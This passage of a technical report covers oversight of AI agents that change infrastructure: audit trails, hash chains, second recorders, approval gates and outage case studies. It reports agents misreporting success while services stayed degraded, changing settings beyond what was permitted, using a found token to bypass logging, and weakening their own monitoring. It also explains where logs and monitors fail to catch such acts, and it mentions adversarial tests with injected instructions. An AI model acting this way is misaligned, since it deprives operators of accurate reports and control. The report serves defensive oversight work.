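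4. **Delete or restore.** If nothing has tried to connect, the operators can delete the replica and keep the snapshot. If something has, they lift the block.

On the last day of the month, the accounting software fails to connect. The operators see the alert, reopen the replica and run the report again. The report is late, but the shop has lost no data, and the operators now know that the report depends on the replica.

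The shop keeps paying for the replica during the wait. At a hypothetical $10 a day, 35 days would cost $350. Deleting the replica at once and relying on the snapshot would save most of that, but the restored copy would contain data only up to the 22nd. The operators would have to create a new replica from the main database before the report could run, using the address and settings in the snapshot.

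A 35-day wait would probably still miss a quarterly or yearly job. To protect against that, the operators could keep the snapshot for 13 months, which usually costs much less than running a replica. They should also treat the deletion at the end of the wait as a new change with its own checks, because the approval from the 22nd will be five weeks old by then.

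## What should an audit trail record, and what can it prove?

An audit trail should let someone who wasn't there work out what an agent proposed, who allowed it, what ran and what happened next. When the shop's accounting report fails at the end of the month, the operators need to know whether the agent broke a rule, the twin missed something or somebody approved the wrong plan. They also need to know how far to trust the trail, since the agent's own software produces some of it.

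### The record of edit (c)

The table shows what the trail might contain if the operators block connections to the replica before deleting it. The details are invented.

| Field | Record for edit (c) | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | R. Diaz, operator: "cut the database's costs" | Ticket system |
| Agent and model | Agent 2.4, with the exact model version | Proxy between agent and model |
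| Instructions | Digests of the system prompt, rules file and task | Proxy between agent and model |
| Plan | Digest `5e1c…`: empty the replica's list of permitted addresses | Pipeline |
| Snapshot | Digest `90ab…`, taken 22 October, 09:40 | Pipeline |
| Rules | Version 14: escalate, because the plan cuts all access to a database | Policy engine |
| Twin result | Passed on traffic from 8–21 October; monthly, quarterly and yearly jobs not tested | Twin |
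| Approval | M. Okafor, 10:12, for plan `5e1c…` and snapshot `90ab…`, valid for one hour | Approval service |
| Credentials | Temporary role, limited to the replica's access rules | AWS |
| Commands | One request at 10:15, with all its arguments | AWS |
| Outcome | 22 October: connections blocked. 31 October: refused a connection from the accounting server; operators reopened the replica | Database and monitoring |
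| Agent's stated reason | "No queries for 21 days, so the replica is unused" | Agent |

These facts become known at different times, so the record is a series of entries with the same change number. Nobody edits an old entry, so when the report fails on 31 October, the monitoring system adds a new one. A digest can identify a plan or a prompt but can't reproduce it, so the shop also has to store the originals.

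A command's arguments are easy to leave out of an audit trail. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent identity requires logs to record the requested action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. If the log contained only "update security group", an investigator couldn't tell edit (a), which opens a port to the whole internet, from a harmless correction.

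The digest of the instructions helps trace faults that spread between projects. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) found that, across 10,008 public repositories, 10.1% of the files that steer coding agents were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. If one of these files contains a bad instruction, its digest can identify the other copies.

### What an investigator could conclude

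The investigator can rule out several explanations for the failed report. The approval records the same plan digest as the pipeline, and AWS's log shows one request with matching arguments, so nobody swapped the plan after Okafor approved it. The rules sent the change to a person, as intended. The database's log confirms that the replica had no queries for 21 days.

The mistake was inferring from those 21 days that nobody needed the replica. The twin's report listed monthly jobs as untested, and Okafor approved the plan anyway.

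The record can't show whether Okafor read the line about monthly jobs or whether the agent chose the replica for the reason it gave.

Because the trail identifies the rules in force at the time, the investigator can run the old plan through them again. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues designed their engine to give the same decision whenever someone replays the same request, evidence and rules. An agent, by contrast, may produce a different plan from the same prompt. The investigator can also try the old plan under today's rules to see whether a later correction would have stopped it.

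### How a hash chain exposes edits

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry depends on the entry before it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use this formula:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is entry *i*, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and ‖ means joining the two. SHA-256 is a common hash function.

Suppose entry 40 contains the twin's result, entry 41 the approval and entry 42 the command. After the report fails, someone deletes "monthly jobs not tested" from entry 40:

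1. The text of entry 40 no longer produces the stored hash h₄₀, so a check would find the edit.
2. To hide it, the person replaces h₄₀ with the hash of the new text. Now h₄₁ is wrong, because the shop computed it from the old h₄₀.
3. The person recomputes h₄₁, h₄₂ and every later hash. The chain is consistent again, but it ends in a different hash.

The chain alone therefore can't expose a rewrite by someone who controls the whole log, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge. To detect one, an outside party has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If the shop's auditor received that hash before the edit, the rewritten chain won't match it. The auditor can also use the copy to detect whether someone has cut entries off the end, since the shortened chain would still be valid on its own. Signatures offer similar protection only if the person rewriting the log doesn't have the signing key.

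The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the auditor received it. If the shop sends a hash once a day, someone could still rewrite up to a day of entries. Other outside parties can do the auditor's job. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, uses a separate service to timestamp its checkpoints, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain.

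### How a Merkle tree proves one entry

To check an old entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry up to the hash they hold. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. The log's software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                   root
           ┌────────┴────────┐
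         H1234             H5678
       ┌───┴───┐         ┌───┴───┐
      H12     H34       H56     H78
     ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐     ┌─┴─┐   ┌─┴─┐
     H1  H2  H3  H4    H5  H6  H7  H8
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root and wants to check entry 3. The shop supplies the entry and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hashes entry 3 to get H3, and combines it with H4 to get H34.
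2. Combines H12 with H34 to get H1234.
3. Combines H1234 with H5678, and compares the result with the root.

If they match, entry 3 was in the log when the auditor received the root. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which helps if they are confidential.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so twenty hashes are enough for 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million. *Right to History* (2026) cites a log of 80 million events that needed 3 KB of proof. Certificate Transparency, a public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, relies on the same structure. It also lets observers confirm that a newer tree still contains the older one, so the operator can't quietly show different people different histories.

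### A valid log can still omit an action

Hashes can show that nobody has altered an entry, but not that every action has one. Zhao proves this with an argument that also applies to database changes. An agent that makes two approved changes and records both leaves the same entries as one that also makes a third, unapproved change without recording it, so checking the hashes can't distinguish the two cases.

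The log is identical in both cases, and all its hashes are valid. A person approved every change in only one case, but nobody can tell which from the log alone. Signatures and outside copies of the hash don't help, because they cover only the entries that somebody wrote.

Designers describe this limit differently. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can be true only of decisions that went through *Mandato*. If an agent found a token and used it to send a request directly to a hosting company, as the PocketOS agent did, the log would show no gap.

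An entry can also be false when it is first written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with the harness of a coding agent, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log. They added a hash chain to the harness, then made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

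Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies in which the model requested several tool calls at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

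Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether someone has altered a log. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 logs and asked models and people whether the logs had been altered. One model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

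### Comparing the log with a second record

A more reliable method is to compare the log with a record that the agent's software doesn't write. Dai and colleagues placed one recorder between the harness and the model, and another where the harness started programs and changed files. An event that appeared only in the recorders' data had been omitted from the harness's log, while an entry that appeared only in the log had been invented or altered.

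In a test with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms in 84 unaltered logs, though it correctly flagged 15 of them for information that SWE-agent had omitted. An earlier test shows that such rules need work. The comparison used only the exceptions that the researchers had listed beforehand, and it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, mostly because of tool output that never went back to the model. These tests used short coding tasks, so the figures may not carry over to infrastructure.

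The location of the second recorder matters too. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test's output to a pass before the model or the log received it, so the recorder on the model's side stored the false pass. The other recorder stored the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

The shop can similarly compare the trail with AWS's log and the database's log. Every change in the trail should match a request in one of those logs, and every request that changes something should match an approved change. The shop needs both logs because commands sent straight to the database bypass AWS's management interface.

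A mismatch between records shows where to look but may not establish what happened. In an example from Zhao, a firm's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Separate accounts for agents and people would remove the last possibility.

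Zhao recommends that anyone making a claim about an agent first specify the policy version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how to decide the result. For example, the shop could claim that a person approved every change to the production database in October. One change with no matching entry in a complete approval log would disprove the claim. To support it, the shop would have to show that its records cover every change and that each change had an approval. If an hour of the approval log is missing, a change whose approval might have been recorded in that hour is undecidable, not a violation.

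An exact copy of the agent's account of its reasons proves that the model produced those words, but not that the words are true or that they explain its actions. In Dai and colleagues' test with invented sentences, one model that was asked what had happened quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 runs. An investigator can still use the account to decide what to check, such as the 21 days without queries.

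### Linking an agent's session to a change

Many infrastructure changes start as a commit, a saved set of edits in git. The commit shows what changed, but usually not which conversation with an agent produced it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, October 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, proposes a signed statement that links the commit to that conversation.

When someone commits the edits, software outside the agent's control signs a statement identifying the commit. The statement gives the location and digest of every session log that contributed to the commit, and lists the models, tools, accountable owner and any reviewers. In the paper's example, three sessions contribute to one commit, and an investigator can start from that commit and retrieve all three logs. If a tool later turns out to be compromised, the investigator can also search for every commit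 that tool influenced.

Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report using them in practice. They recommend linking the sessions to the commit that reaches the main branch, because git gives a commit a new identifier when someone edits its history.

The contents of a statement also need checking. In the paper's example, the reviewer is also the owner, so a rule that only required a reviewer would let people review their own work. The sample session log has an entry for a file of code written by the agent, but the hash listed for that file is the hash of an empty file. The paper's values are only illustrative, but a real log with the same error could still have a valid signature.

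A link to the commit doesn't fully explain a change in production, because the plan that Terraform derives from the commit also depends on the live system. The evidence chain in He and Yu's OpenKedge covers the later steps. It links the agent's proposal, the facts that OpenKedge gathered, the policy decision, the limits on execution and the result. An organisation could connect this chain to the commit by putting the commit's identifier in the proposal.

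### Requiring a record before execution

An audit trail can block a change if the change can't run without an entry. OpenKedge permits an action only if it produces a linked record. JFrog's design blocks a deployment if the signed statement is missing, its signature fails or a session log doesn't match its digest. Other trails only explain a change afterwards. In Madatha's system, the agent reports which files and tests belong to each requirement, and people can audit those links later. If the agent doesn't report a link, people may not notice until the change has taken effect.

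A blocking trail needs two entries for each action, because the result doesn't exist until the action has run. The enforcement point records the plan and approval, executes the change, and then records the result. If it crashes between the two entries, operators can see that the result is missing and check whether the change happened.

OpenKedge's log rejects any result that doesn't match an approved contract, and He and Yu use this to guarantee that every recorded change was authorised. They assume that nobody has compromised the log itself. But if someone makes an unauthorised change by another route, the log will leave out the event that an investigator most needs to see. It would be safer to record the event and mark it as unauthorised.

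An audit trail that blocks changes when evidence is missing also depends on the settings around it. Kainan and Hershman warn that GitHub treats a skipped check as a passed one, so a check for missing evidence has to report a failure explicitly. They also keep the logs and signing key out of the agent's reach, which is sensible because agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring. If the logging service fails, a strict gate will block all changes, including urgent repairs.

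### Cost, secrets and personal data

Writing the trail adds little delay. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' service averaged 10.4 milliseconds per request, including the rule check and audit entry. OpenKedge peaked at 3,200 changes a second while storing its records in a database. Storage is a larger burden. Dai and colleagues' second record had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked. In practice it was 2.78 times their size, because it kept every version of files that two harnesses repeatedly rewrote.

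A detailed log can also expose secrets. If an agent opens a settings file that contains a password, the password may end up in the session log, and a log that nobody can edit will keep it. The logging software should remove passwords and tokens before it writes each entry. If one gets through, the operators have to replace that password or token.

Researchers differ on how much detail to keep. Kainan and Hershman want session logs to be as complete as possible, including prompts and tool results. Zhao wants the second record to contain only the fields needed to test a claim, with limits on who can access it and how long it is kept. A fuller log makes unexpected failures easier to investigate but collects more customer data.

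Some techniques reduce this conflict. *Mandato* can store a hash in place of a sensitive value, so the company can reveal the value later and prove that it matches. An attacker could work out something like a phone number from a plain hash by hashing every possible number, but adding a long random value before hashing prevents this. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events and can reveal them one at a time. If each customer's data had its own encryption key, the company could make that data unreadable by destroying the key, without breaking the hash chain.

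In JFrog's design, a company can delete a session log that contains personal data and keep the signed statement about it. The statement still shows that the log existed, but an investigator can no longer read what the agent did, and a gate that checks the log again will block the change. The statement also contains personal data, because it must name an owner by login or email address.

### What laws and standards require

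The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems that can log events automatically and that people can oversee effectively during use. Kainan and Hershman explain that, after amendments in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Providers and users of these systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

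The shop's cost-cutting agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that serves as a safety component in running an electricity supply probably would, because Annex III covers such systems. Six months may be too short for investigating infrastructure changes, since a job that runs once a year could fail after the relevant logs are gone.

The Act doesn't prescribe a format for agents' session logs. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September 2026, and a European one was awaiting approval.

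**NIST SP 800-53** is a US catalogue of security controls that is mandatory for federal agencies' systems. Its change control, CM-3, requires the review, decision and records described at the start of this report. Tenable's *CM-4(1)* describes an additional control that requires a separate test environment for high-impact systems. The separation may be physical or logical, but tests must not affect live operations, and live data must not leak into the test environment. A digital twin with no connections to production could meet this requirement.

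**NERC CIP-010** is one of the mandatory reliability standards that NERC writes for the North American power grid. The current version, CIP-010-4, requires utilities to test any change to the recorded configuration of their most critical computer systems before making it in production, where this is technically feasible. They may test in production in a way that minimises harm, or use a test environment and document how it differs from production. The tests cover cybersecurity protections, so passing them doesn't show that a change won't interrupt the power supply.

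In March 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, as part of a set of standards adapted to virtual machines. According to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), they apply from the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order takes effect. The order took effect on 26 May 2026, so the standards should apply from 1 July 2028, although Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028. Utilities may adopt the standards early on one of three dates, the first of which was 26 November 2026.

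A change to an agent's model may not trigger these requirements. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's model update can alter how an AI tool behaves without changing the configuration that CIP-010 tracks. If the audit trail records the exact model version used for every change, a utility can at least find out afterwards which changes the updated model proposed.

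## How well do the checks hold when tested together?

Researchers have tested several of the checks together on a digital twin of a power grid, and no run broke any rules. Other tests show that an agent can stay within its rules and still fail to repair a system, or make it worse.

### An assistant for the Greek power grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant for operators of a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity across a country. An operator types a question, such as how heavily the lines were loaded at a certain hour. A language model chooses a tool to run on a digital twin of the Greek grid, and the tool calculates the answer. The twin has 46 lines and uses real measurements.

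Between the model and the twin sits a program that the researchers call the governance layer, which acts as both policy engine and enforcement point. The model can send it only two kinds of message, a request to run a tool or a final answer. The layer enforces four invariants:

- **Only listed tools run.** There are nine, and the layer also checks each request's arguments before running the tool.
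- **No run exceeds its step budget**, which is normally five steps.
- **No action with side effects runs without approval.** This rule covers three tools. One simulates the failure of a power line and the other two start new forecasts.
- **Every number comes from a backend result.** The backend is the set of programs that do the calculations. Where an answer needs a number, the model writes a label such as F1, and the layer fills in the value with its unit and time. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and delivers a standard summary of the results.

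When the model requests one of the three tools with side effects, the layer pauses and issues an approval token. The token works once, expires after five minutes, and is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments. If two requests use the same token at the same time, the layer accepts only one. But the token isn't tied to the state of the grid, so it stays valid even if the measurements change before the operator approves.

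The test had 118 tasks. Of these, 62 were ordinary questions, 12 needed approval, and 30 involved malformed requests, missing data or failing services. The other 14 were adversarial and involved instructions hidden in the operator's request or in data that a tool returned, false claims of authority, attempts to reuse a token, or corrupted measurements.

Mylonas and colleagues ran every task five times with their main model, Mistral-Nemo 12B, for 590 runs. They then ran every task three times with each of four models, for another 1,416 runs. They scored the runs from the audit trail, not from the models' own accounts.

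The main model completed 93.7% of its runs successfully, and success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% across the four models. No run with any model broke an invariant, although the main model asked for unlisted tools 15 times and the layer had to block those requests. Making the main model's output more random made it worse at choosing tools, but the rules still held. Requests took about two seconds, most of it spent running the language model, and the layer added only 12 to 16 milliseconds.

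### What broke without each control

The researchers also switched off one control at a time and reran the tasks that depended on it:

| Control switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| Argument checks | 18 of 36 malformed requests ran |
| Tool list | All 9 requests for unlisted tools got past the layer, and failed only because no such tools existed |
| Approval | All 45 actions that needed approval ran without it |
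| Step budget | 33 of 78 runs took more than five steps, and one made 14 calls |
| Both controls on numbers | 9 of 132 answers contained numbers that no result supported |

To check that the second result was not luck, the researchers added a harmless tool to the backend and left it off the list. The tool ran only when the list was switched off.

When any one of the four controls on actions was switched off, the other rules held as well as before, so the controls don't interfere with each other. But they also don't back each other up, since without the approval gate, nothing else in the system stopped any of the 45 actions. Operators should therefore treat the system as several separate protections, each of which can fail completely.

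The two controls on numbers overlap. One gives the model a short summary instead of the raw data, and the other is a final check of its answer. When the researchers removed only the summaries, the model broke the rule about labels in 60 of 132 answers, but the final check caught all 60. Without the final check, one unsupported number reached the operator.

Removing the whole layer had a much larger effect. The same model then ran all 45 actions that needed approval without getting approval, and only 39.2% of its answers had full support for their numbers. It still chose the right tool 95.2% of the time, compared with 96.8% before, so most of the damage came from how it reported the results.

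The figure of 45 out of 45 is less alarming than it sounds, because in 36 of those runs the operator had asked for that very action, and there was no gate to make the model wait for confirmation. The result shows that the model did not pause on its own, which supports putting the gate outside the model.

The researchers also kept the layer but replaced the model with a simple program that matched requests to tools by fixed rules. No invariant broke, but success fell to 82.2%. The safety properties don't depend on the model, which is there to understand requests.

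### What 1,416 clean runs can show

Suppose every run has the same probability *p* of obeying the rules, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs are all clean is then pⁿ. A common way to set a lower bound on *p* is to find the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 99.49% for 590 runs and 99.79% for 1,416 runs. A system that broke a rule once in every 473 runs would still have a 5% chance of completing all 1,416 without a violation. After n runs without a violation, the violation rate could still be as high as approximately 3/n.

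The bound is weaker for approvals, at 98.35%, because only 180 of the 1,416 runs needed approval. That would allow one violation in about 61 runs. A control room that handled 1,000 requests needing approval each month could take 16 unapproved actions a month and still be consistent with the test results.

Even these figures assume that the 180 runs were independent. The runs were 15 tasks, each repeated three times on four models. At the main setting the models had no deliberate randomness, so a repeat was often close to a copy of the first run. If each task counted only once, the bound would be 0.05^(1/15), or about 82%. Neither 98% nor 82% is quite right, because nobody knows how much new information each repeat added.

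The formula describes future runs that resemble the test runs, and live operation differs from those in a more basic way. Operators will ask for things that the 118 tasks don't include, engineers will add tools, and attackers will look for a request that works. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds describe a fixed benchmark under the tested conditions.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because the layer is ordinary code, and code that rejects a used token once will reject it again. For a control like this, whether any input or route can get past it matters more than the number of clean runs. Proofs such as those for Cedar address that question more directly than another thousand runs would.

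### Runs that kept the rules and got the task wrong

The test software played the operator and approved the model's proposals, so the study measured whether an approval existed, not whether anyone had thought about it. In three runs, the operator asked about two power lines, but the model proposed a simulation with only one. The software approved the proposal, and the layer ran it as approved. The approval rule held, although the operator got only part of what they had asked for. A person might have noticed the missing line, though perhaps not after approving fifty correct proposals that day.

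The rule about numbers has a similar gap. In 11 runs the main model chose the wrong tool or arguments, for example by reading the solar forecast to answer a question about wind. Every number in those answers was real and correctly labelled. An operator who read the labels could have spotted the mistake, and the researchers plan to test whether operators do.

The study also leaves out much of the pipeline, including staged rollout and rollback. None of the nine tools could switch a real line on or off, so a wrong approval had no physical consequences.

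The four models were small, with 12 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models would probably choose tools better, and they would also be safe behind the same layer if they had no other way to act. But many infrastructure agents have a command line, network access and files that may contain credentials. The Greek assistant had none of these, and that restriction may have contributed as much to the clean record as the four rules did.

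### How often agents repair faults correctly

If agents nearly always made the right change, the checks would matter less. SREGym, the test environment that Clark and colleagues built, gives some idea of how often they do. It has 90 problems in live test systems. The researchers tried three agents with different models, and ran each combination three times per problem, with and without background disturbances:

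| Result | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 38.1% | 72.6% |
| Successful repair | 40.4% | 78.5% |
| Both in the same run | 26.7% | 60.7% |

When agents misdiagnosed a fault, their repair still worked 22% to 62% of the time, sometimes because they recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy. When they diagnosed the fault correctly, the repair failed 11% to 32% of the time. An approver who judged changes only by the agent's explanation would therefore reject some that work and approve some that don't.

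The agents failed completely on some faults. In one problem, a disk returned occasional read errors. In three runs each, two of the agents blamed the application's error handling, and neither suggested checking the disk.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 repair tasks in realistic business applications. Twelve of the tasks involved more than one fault. The best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time, but this test is stricter, so the result doesn't mean agents have stopped improving. A repair counts only if the service recovers under continuing traffic, the fix survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and the agent changes nothing outside the task's limits.

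There were 1,948 failures, some of which had more than one cause:

- In 448, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit.
- In 782, the repair held at first but did not survive a restart or the next trigger.
- In 756, the agent declared the job finished while the service was still performing badly.

A policy engine with the right list of settings could have refused the changes in the first group, but it would not have stopped those in the other two groups, which require measurements after the change. Agents also spoiled correct repairs. In 38 runs, for example, the agent fixed a connection pool and then raised its size above the safe maximum.

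People may still be much better than automated systems at some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live PostgreSQL databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to continuous operation behind a policy check. They injected about 60 faults into a running application over an hour, so that around six were active at any time. Every two minutes, an agent read the alerts and could change the system. A policy layer checked the target of each change and limited how many changes the agent could make.

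No agent attempted any of the operations that the test forbids outright, such as deleting the whole environment. But in the main runs, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before they expired, and the best overall score was 41.3 out of 100. With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the nine language-model agents left users with 24% to 51% more degraded service than in a run with no intervention. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four agents reduced degradation by 6% to 23%.

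The conditions were deliberately harsh. Most faults lasted only four to twelve minutes, they came at 60 an hour, which is rare in real systems, and the models were cheap. One agent tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the policy layer rejected before it found the right remedy, a rollback, too late for it to work. I would not use these figures to predict how agents perform on an ordinary day, but they show that a policy layer can work as designed while the service behind it gets worse.

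### How companies restrict agents in practice

Companies that run agents on real work mostly limit how much the agents do on their own. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use between July and October 2025, and interviewed 20 teams. Among those who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, engineers set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent filled in the details.

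The interviews covered several agents that work on infrastructure or software:

- One investigates incidents and writes bug reports, but can't modify production.
- Another recommends repairs, which engineers then carry out.
- Three can write changes, but only into a sandbox, where fixed rules check the result before it goes any further.
- One has the same permissions as the person using it, which is the arrangement AWS had with Kiro.

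A limit on the number of steps an agent can take is easy to enforce and keeps the agent from straying far from its task, but it offers little protection against a single destructive action. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted the company's storage volume with one call.

The answers are self-reported, and many participants came through the researchers' professional networks. The survey probably missed teams that withdrew their agents after serious failures. The data is a year old, and agents can now work unaided for much longer, so teams may have loosened some of the limits. Pan and colleagues found that reliability was the teams' main difficulty, but they didn't collect outage rates, so we can't tell from the survey whether the restrictions work.

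### Google's cooling controller

Layered checks on an autonomous controller are older than language-model agents. In 2016 Google began using a system that recommended settings for cooling its data centres, and operators applied them by hand. The operators found this too much work. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the next version, which controlled the cooling directly:

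1. Every five minutes, the system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and any that broke the operators' safety limits, then chose the one that would use the least energy.
4. The control system at the data centre checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out.

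If the controller broke a limit anyway, it switched to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time and return to conventional rules. Google deliberately kept the controller within a narrow range of settings, which gave up some of the possible savings.

After nine months, the controller was saving about 30% of the energy used for cooling. Gamble and Gao describe its operation as safe, but they don't report how often the local system rejected an action or operators took over.

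Later results were more modest. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane, reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these as live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect.

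Cooling is also an easier case than most cloud infrastructure. The controller adjusts a known set of equipment, sensors measure the effects, and a slightly wrong setting can be corrected five minutes later. Fixed temperature limits cover much of what can go wrong, but no similarly short list of limits covers everything an agent might do with a database and a command line.

### Outage rates with and without the checks

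None of these studies compares outage rates in live systems with and without such a pipeline. The Greek study comes closest, because it ran the same model with and without the governance layer, but it counted broken rules on a benchmark. SRE-Marathon compared using an agent with using none, and every agent had the policy layer. Aether's tests counted the faulty changes that Aether blocked, and UndoBench measured recovery from lost replies.

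Checks that do well in separate tests won't necessarily reduce outages. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and found that improving one layer of an agent system often doesn't improve the final outcome. For example, a digital twin might catch many faulty changes that staged rollout would have stopped anyway, so adding the twin would barely reduce outages.

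A proper comparison looks feasible for a large organisation. Suppose 1.6% of changes normally lead to an incident, as in the FCA's data, and a new check halves that rate. A trial with about 2,900 changes in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the changes are independent. The firms in the FCA's sample made over a million changes in a year.

Few companies would let an agent's changes through unchecked for an experiment. They could instead put every change through the rules, approval and staged rollout, and randomly choose half of them for a twin test as well. That would measure what the twin adds to the other checks, which is usually what a company needs to know when deciding whether to build one. The trial should also count delays and good changes that the twin blocked, since blocking every change would prevent every outage those changes could cause.

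## How do the checks themselves fail?

A defect in a check can let a harmful change through, and a check can also cause an outage itself. Five operators' reports on large outages between 2021 and 2025 describe both kinds of failure. The operators don't attribute any of these outages to an AI agent, but an agent's changes would go through the same kinds of check.

### An audit tool that let a command through

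Facebook connects its data centres through a private network, the backbone. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity. The command instead disconnected every data centre. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one, according to the company's account in Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021).

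A second safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing themselves to the rest of the internet when they can't reach the data centres. This is sensible if one site loses its connection, because users can reach another. But with the whole backbone down, every site failed this check and stopped announcing its DNS servers, so nobody could find them even though they were still running.

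The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk from Facebook's parent company, Meta. The DNS failure had disabled many of the tools engineers would normally use for repairs, so they had to work inside the data centres, where security procedures delayed their access. They also had to restore traffic carefully, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have endangered the electrical systems.

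Facebook promised stronger testing and more drills. But when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, the company had nothing to add to its original post. The exact command and bug remain unknown, so outsiders can't tell whether these measures address the problem.

### A validator that relied on a wrong description

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. The program on each computer, the sensor, regularly receives small files of detection rules, and a Content Validator checks these files before release. On 19 July 2024 it approved a file that crashed millions of Windows devices, by the count of The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how:

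1. A definitions file stated that one type of rule could examine 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20.
2. Until that day, every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st position, which accepts any value, so the sensor never looked for the missing input.
3. A new rule required a specific value there. The validator compared the rule with the definitions file, which listed 21 inputs, and approved it.
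4. The sensor tried to read a 21st input, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer.

CrowdStrike's validator matched the definitions file but not the sensor. Any model that stands in for a live system, including a digital twin, can differ from that system in this way. Cedar's developers use random tests to look for such mismatches. CrowdStrike had 12 automated test cases for this rule type, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st position.

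Four earlier releases of such rules had worked in production, and CrowdStrike's preliminary review cites that record and trust in the validator as a basis for the July release. But none of the earlier releases had used the 21st input, so their success was no evidence about it.

CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific value, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it. New rule files go first to a small group of computers, then to wider groups, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

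### A policy service that crashed on its own data

Google Cloud's Service Control program checks customers' requests against policies and quotas (limits on how much each customer may use). Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on how the program failed.

On 29 May 2025, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The release caused no problems because the new code ran only if a policy called for it, and none did yet. On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the system. Quotas apply globally, so the system copied the change to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly worldwide.

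A staged rollout tests only the code that runs during it. Google had rolled out the program in stages, but not the data the program read. Google concluded that a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on gradually, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

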